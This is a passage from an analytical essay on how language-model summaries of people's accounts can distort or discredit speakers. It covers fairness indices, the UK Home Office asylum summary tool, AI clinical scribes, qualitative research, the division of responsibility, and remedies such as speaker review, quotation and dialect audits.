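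One of these, the Hoover index, gives the share of the total that would have to move from people above the average to people below it to make everyone equal. Suppose that summaries keep 90% of the meaning of five employees' complaints and 30% of another five's. The average is 60%, and the index is 0.25. The index would be the same whether the badly served employees all spoke AAE or were a random mixture of dialects, so it can't show whether dialect is related to the problem. Quaresmini and colleagues use a dissimilarity index for that, which measures how far two groups are separated. If we sort the ten summaries into good and bad ones, this index is 1 when all the bad ones belong to AAE speakers and all the good ones to speakers of the other dialect, and 0 when both dialects have the same proportion of bad ones.

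Their simulation shows why the two kinds of index should be used together. They modelled a social network of 100 people in two equal groups, and had the platform boost the influence of either one group or 50 people chosen at random. The random boost made attention more unequal overall, but boosting one group separated the two groups much more. An auditor who looked only at overall inequality would have wrongly judged the random boost to be the more worrying policy for social justice.

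The proposal gives auditors something to track over time, but it has weaknesses when applied to restatements. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so believing someone too much counts the same as believing them too little. Quaresmini and colleagues, however, mean to measure only shortfalls and leave excesses for later work. The Hoover index also implies that a good can be moved from one person to another, but making a colleague's summary less accurate doesn't make the employee's more accurate.

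Quaresmini and colleagues say that a deficit is an injustice only when it is systematic and structured by identity prejudice. They also warn that a poor proxy for credibility could hide the harm it is supposed to reveal. Their indices therefore measure the deficit more fully but don't settle whether it is an injustice. Using the indices also requires someone to choose a value for I*.

### Compared with what?

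Suppose a company's human note-takers keep 75% of the important details in complaints made in standard English and 60% of those in African American English (AAE), while a model keeps 90% and 70%. AAE speakers do better with the model than with the note-takers, but they fall further behind standard English speakers, because the gap grows from 15 to 20 percentage points.

Measured against a perfect listener, who would keep everything, they lose 30% of the details and their colleagues lose 10%. This baseline is useful for measurement because it doesn't treat anyone's existing prejudices as normal. But it is too strict as a standard for injustice, because every summary leaves something out. It may not even be well defined for credibility. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez doubt that a speaker is owed any exact amount of it, because two unprejudiced hearers can reasonably differ in how cautious they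 are.

Compared with the note-takers, the model gives AAE speakers a gain of 10 points, although the gap between them and their colleagues grows from 15 to 20 points. An employer deciding whether to buy the model needs this comparison. But a typical note-taker is a poor standard for what people deserve. American clinicians use words that express doubt more often when writing about Black patients, so a model could match them exactly and still pass on an injustice.

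A wrong record can be worse than none, even though almost any summary can seem better than nothing. For many people, the realistic alternative to a summary is no record at all, because no company will pay someone to write up 2,000 interviews. But if there had been no summary, the HR officer would have had to ask the employee what happened, and the officer may see no need to ask after reading one.

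Comparing the summary with no record helps to decide whether it harmed her, but whether it wronged her depends on what she was owed. A better standard for that than any of the three is what a careful note-taker would write if they knew her dialect and had the time the job allows. That standard excuses leaving out a minor detail to save space, but not writing "is changing", because a note-taker who knew the rule for habitual "be" would just as easily have written "keeps messing with". Equal treatment alone wouldn't be enough, since the company could close the 20-point gap by making its summaries of standard English worse.

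## Who answers for a bad restatement, and what reduces the risk

Careful note-takers who know the speaker's dialect and have enough time are scarce in places where decisions depend on restatements. British asylum officials, doctors in many countries and some academic researchers now use language models for part of this work.

| | Asylum interviews (UK) | Clinical notes | Qualitative research |
|---|---|---|---|
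| Who speaks | The claimant, often through an interpreter | The patient, sometimes through a relative or interpreter | The interviewee |
| Who reads the restatement | The caseworker who decides the claim | The clinician who signs it, then other staff and insurers | The researcher, then readers of the study |
| Whether the speaker sees it | No | Often possible, but afterwards | Only if the researcher sends it |
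| Who can correct it | The caseworker, by going back to the transcript | The clinician; the patient can ask | The researcher |

### Asylum interviews

Caseworkers at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decide asylum claims using interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024 the ministry tested a tool that summarises these transcripts. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with summaries got through a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. A sample of decisions from each group were of similar quality.

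However, specialists had checked every summary before the caseworkers saw it and had removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore suggests that decisions don't suffer when somebody removes the bad summaries first. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Only 26 caseworkers answered a survey about the tool, and six of them (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. The pilot was too small to test properly whether the tool affected some groups of claimants differently.

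In April 2026, all asylum caseworkers got the tool, which runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Much of what the public has learned about it since comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group campaigns for digital rights and wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. They failed 22% at first review and 30 of the 56 they examined a second time, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

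The two error rates measure different things, so they don't show that errors have more than doubled since the pilot. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) quotes the department's test, under which a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for that can't fail a summary by itself. The pilot's 9%, however, included summaries with missing information.

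Open Rights Group puts the share of summaries checked at 0.3%, dividing 203 by the roughly 70,000 cases it estimates the department handled in those months. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced, so the true share may be higher. Even so, the caseworker is now the only check on the great majority of summaries.

The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must still read all the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is not quite fair, because people who know the outline of a story read the full version faster, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher. But people who read fast because they think they know the story are probably more likely to miss whatever doesn't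 fit it.

The claimant is best placed to notice an omission. Claimants receive the transcript and can clarify it, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025), but they never see the summary, and nobody tells them that a model wrote one. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion*, which the campaign group commissioned from lawyers, argues that fairness entitles claimants to know about the tool and see its output, and that keeping them uninformed is "likely to be unlawful". The opinion is legal advice to one side and does not have the force of a court ruling.

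An official inspection may follow. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the borders inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information in October 2026 while choosing topics for next year. The Home Office replied that its tools do not make decisions and that it will publish updated evaluations.

### Clinical notes

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the clinician edits and signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, none involving a real patient. They had two AI models try to refute each suspected error in the resulting 565 notes, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error that survived. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. In one consultation the clinician retracted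 a treatment, but two of the scribes recorded it as delivered.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. Under different standards, between 28% and 97% of a sample of the same notes counted as faulty. Doctors also make mistakes. Fox and colleagues cite one company's comparison in which 31% of its scribe's notes contained invented content, as did 20% of the notes physicians wrote about the same consultations.

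Scribes also confuse who said what. Misattributed statements and mistaken identities made up 9.5% of the safety problems that clinicians reported in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), and omitted discussion made up 15.1%. The risk of misattribution is probably greater in India, where relatives often speak on a patient's behalf. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers train most transcription systems on Western consultations between two people. A summary might then present a mother-in-law's opinion as the patient's own.

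There is reason to doubt that the usual safeguard, a clinician reading every note before signing it, makes notes fairer. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians at a Californian health system signed, and searched both for 251 terms that earlier researchers had listed as stigmatising. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions, so the clinicians added more of this language than they removed.

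Some of the additions are words that affect a speaker's credibility. "States" appeared 360 times in the drafts and 1,674 times in the signed notes, while "apparently" went from at most 38 to 1,148. The models' drafts also used "believes" 3,440 times, and clinicians left most of these in. The word list is crude, since about a third of its matches in the drafts were "control", which doctors also use about blood pressure. The figures also cover all patients together, so they can't show whether the scribes' or the clinicians' wording cast more doubt on some groups than others.

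American patients can read their notes through online portals, but only after the clinician has signed them. By the time a patient finds an error, other staff may already have acted on the note.

### Qualitative research

Researchers who interview people have argued about language models more openly than asylum officials or doctors have. In 2025, several hundred of them signed an open letter rejecting generative AI for reflexive qualitative analysis, in which researchers interpret what people say while examining how their own background shapes the interpretation. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed the best-known form of the method, helped write the letter. The signatories argued that a model can't make meaning, that research about people's lives should remain human work, and that the technology harms workers and the environment.

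Defenders reply that a researcher can treat a model's suggested themes much like a colleague's, as a reason to reread the interviews, and still do the interpreting. They add that much qualitative research is not reflexive and only sorts answers into categories.

The study of Indian scribes illustrates the disagreement. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed staff at four organisations, and one researcher sorted the transcripts into themes. They present the result as one systematic interpretation and don't claim that a second researcher would have reached the same one. That is respectable because somebody takes responsibility for the interpretation and can explain it. If a model had chosen the themes and the researchers had only skimmed the transcripts, nobody could do that. The letter is persuasive about this kind of research, but much less so about sorting 2,000 survey answers by topic.

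Interviewees depend on the researcher more than the table suggests. Researchers usually promise confidentiality, so readers of the study can't ask for the transcripts. Some researchers send interviewees a draft of the findings (member checking), but many don't.

### Dividing the responsibility

Suppose an asylum claimant describes two arrests, the summary mentions one, and the caseworker refuses the claim because a single arrest doesn't show persecution.

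On the people-only view, the caseworker is the first person responsible, since they had the transcript and a duty to read it. If they skimmed it because the summary looked complete, the Home Office shares the fault for supplying summaries without page references. It has little excuse for not knowing the risk, now that its own specialists have failed 22% of the summaries in a sample. But Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and carelessness isn't prejudice. Nobody has shown that the tool makes more errors for some nationalities than for others. The claimant has therefore suffered a serious wrong that may not be a testimonial injustice.

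People who think that models commit these injustices would want to know whether the model drops details more often from the accounts of people like the claimant. If it does, they would say the model wronged her. They would still have to turn to people for a remedy, because a model can't reopen a claim.

The structural view spreads responsibility most widely. If claimants from some countries get worse interpreters and so worse summaries, the Home Office, its suppliers and the interpreting agencies all share a duty to change that. Medina would put most of the burden on the Home Office because it has the most power. On the misreading view, an accurate version was available and went unused, so responsibility falls on whoever could have used it.

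A developer's share of the blame depends on what it sold. OpenAI supplied a general model, and the Home Office decided to use it for asylum interviews and won't publish the instructions it gives the model. A scribe company designs and sells the whole product, so it has more to answer for. Jaiswal and colleagues found that Indian developers each test their scribes on their own data with their own measures, so hospitals can't compare them. A hospital that can't test what it buys has some excuse, though it could refuse to buy until the company shows results for patients like the hospital's. An academic who runs interviews through a model bears all the blame, because they choose the tool, read the output and publish the result.

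In practice, an institution that uses these tools has much the same duties under all four views. It should test the tools on the people whose accounts it handles, keep the original accounts, and reopen any decision that relied on a bad summary. The views differ on what the claimant is owed besides a new decision. On the people-only view, whoever was at fault owes her an apology. On the structural view, there may be no one who owes her an apology, and she may instead be owed a reform that comes too late to help her.

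### What people get in return

A fair assessment has to include what happens without the models. *An inspection of asylum casework August 2020 to May 2021* found caseworkers openly disbelieving claimants in interviews. Claimants filled in questionnaires beforehand, but caseworkers didn't always have time to read them. Those caseworkers might have read a one-page summary.

In Indian government hospitals, a doctor may see more than 200 patients a day for about two minutes each. An AI scribe that captures most of what a patient says could easily produce a better record than a doctor writing hurried notes between patients. Scribes can also pick up details that the people in the room miss. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, an interpreter left out a Spanish-speaking parent's remark that a child wheezed, and one scribe recovered the wheezing from the Spanish. But when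 the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well, the same scribe wrote "no other hearing problems", which the patient had never said.

Direct comparisons with people are less encouraging. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with eleven AI scribe products and eighteen human note-takers, in which blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every measure. But the experiment used only five standard cases, and the human note-takers were presumably less tired than clinicians at the end of a busy day.

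The asylum tool hasn't visibly sped up decisions either. According to Open Rights Group's analysis, the Home Office has made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. Many other things affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slows caseworkers down, but they make it hard to defend the tool on the grounds that it speeds up decisions.

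The benefit is clearest for accounts that nobody would otherwise read, such as a university's boxes of old interviews or most of the 3,000 responses to a council's housing plan. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so replacing it may be the cheapest way to get better asylum summaries. A newer model would still need the same tests.

### Showing the speaker the summary

Only the speaker knows for certain what she meant, so the most direct remedy is to let her check the summary. The Home Office already sends claimants their transcripts. Adding a summary of a page or two would cost little, apart from translation for those who don't read English. The evaluations of the asylum tool and the scribes didn't test this kind of check, so it's unclear how many errors speakers would catch.

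Speakers can't always object safely. An employee may approve anything HR shows her if she thinks her supervisor will hear that she complained. An asylum claimant who corrects a date may fear that the caseworker will treat the correction as an inconsistency. This is Peet's point about people who have to disown things they never said. Institutions can reduce this risk by having someone who isn't involved in the decision take the corrections, and by ruling that correcting a machine's summary doesn't count against the speaker. They should also let people decline to review the summary, because rereading an account of torture can be distressing.

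Reading notes back also takes time. A doctor who sees 200 patients a day would spend 100 minutes on it at 30 seconds per note. The doctor could instead read back one sentence stating the patient's main complaint, because a misreading there would probably do the most damage.

### Keeping the speaker's words

Quoting the most important passages lets the reader see what the speaker said, and a simple program can check that each quotation matches the transcript exactly. Page references make it easier to check the rest. Some caseworkers in the Home Office pilot said the summaries saved them little time because they had no references, so adding references should help with both accuracy and speed.

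A quotation helps only a reader who understands it. An HR officer who doesn't know habitual "be" could misread "be messing" as easily as a model could. Quoting also exposes the speaker to any prejudice the reader has about her dialect. Putting a paraphrase beside the quotation, as in "She says her supervisor keeps messing with her hours ('be messing with my hours')," deals with the misreading but does little about the prejudice.

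A model can likewise keep a culture-specific term and add a gloss, or brief explanation. The Shona patient's note could read "kufungisisa ('thinking too much'), which she traces to burial rites left undone." But the gloss can be wrong. "Kufungisisa (depression)" would look more respectful than the original summary while repeating its mistake. A textbook gloss can also attribute to the patient a belief that other Shona speakers hold but she doesn't. The safest gloss is the patient's own explanation, and if she hasn't given one, the clinician should ask her.

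Choosing neutral verbs is the easiest remedy. An instruction to write "says" and never "claims" takes one line, and a program can search for violations. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the rule should also apply to the people who edit the summaries. But a model that applies the rule too broadly might turn "I think it was Tuesday" into "She says it was Tuesday", which would make an honest witness look wrong if it was actually Wednesday.

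### Access to the original

All these remedies work better if the reader can go back to the original account, but the record of it may be incomplete. According to *Asylum interviews in the UK*, the transcript is sometimes only the caseworker's notes. When an interpreter was involved, even a full English transcript contains the interpreter's mistakes, so the institution should keep the recording too.

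The main weakness of giving readers access to the original accounts is that they may not use it, since they have summaries because they lack time for the originals. A manager could set aside one case in 20 for a full comparison of the summary with the original, which would at least show how often the summaries mislead. In research, only the team can see the originals because participants were promised confidentiality, so a second team member would have to do the checking.

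### Audits and community review

Dialect-swap audits, which compare summaries of the same account written in two dialects, can find a bias that no reader of single summaries would notice. Such an audit could easily go wrong if the standard for counting errors varied. When Fox and colleagues had a model review the same suspected errors twice, it confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. An auditor must therefore apply the same standard to both sets of summaries, preferably without knowing which dialect each summary came from. If the auditor counts every trivial slip, nearly every summary in both sets will fail, and a real gap between the dialects may disappear.

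Swapping dialects won't work for most asylum interviews, because an interpreter's English replaces the claimant's own way of speaking. The Home Office could compare failure rates by nationality instead, but it would need to check many more summaries than the 203 it checked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 25%, it would have to check about 1,100 summaries for each of the two nationalities being compared.

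The institution also needs people who share the speaker's dialect or culture to decide what counts as a failure. They can write test cases, correct glosses and spot losses that automatic scoring would miss. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that most published evaluations of AI scribes have covered mainly English-speaking patients, so much of this work remains to be done. Jaiswal and colleagues want a public collection of real Indian consultations in several languages, which would let hospitals test products before buying them.

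Reviewers from a community don't all agree, and no Shona speaker can say what every other Shona speaker means by kufungisisa. Institutions also tend to expect reviewers to work for free. In asylum cases, letting a compatriot read the file can endanger the claimant, so reviewers should work on invented or thoroughly anonymised accounts.

### Declining to summarise

An institution can also decide to give the reader some accounts in full. This makes most sense when a great deal depends on the exact words, as in an asylum claim based on what a soldier said at a checkpoint. But full accounts take longer to read, which may put the speaker at a disadvantage. If a company summarised complaints in standard English and left those in AAE unsummarised to avoid misreading them, a busy officer would probably deal with the summaries first. Similarly, in Arnold and colleagues' urn game, a model that avoided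 judging people by race ended up ignoring more of the Black reporters. Any rule about what to leave unsummarised should therefore depend on the length of the account or the stakes, not on who is speaking.

A length rule alone would have helped the employee, because the model's eight-word summary is longer than the seven-word original, "My supervisor be messing with my hours."
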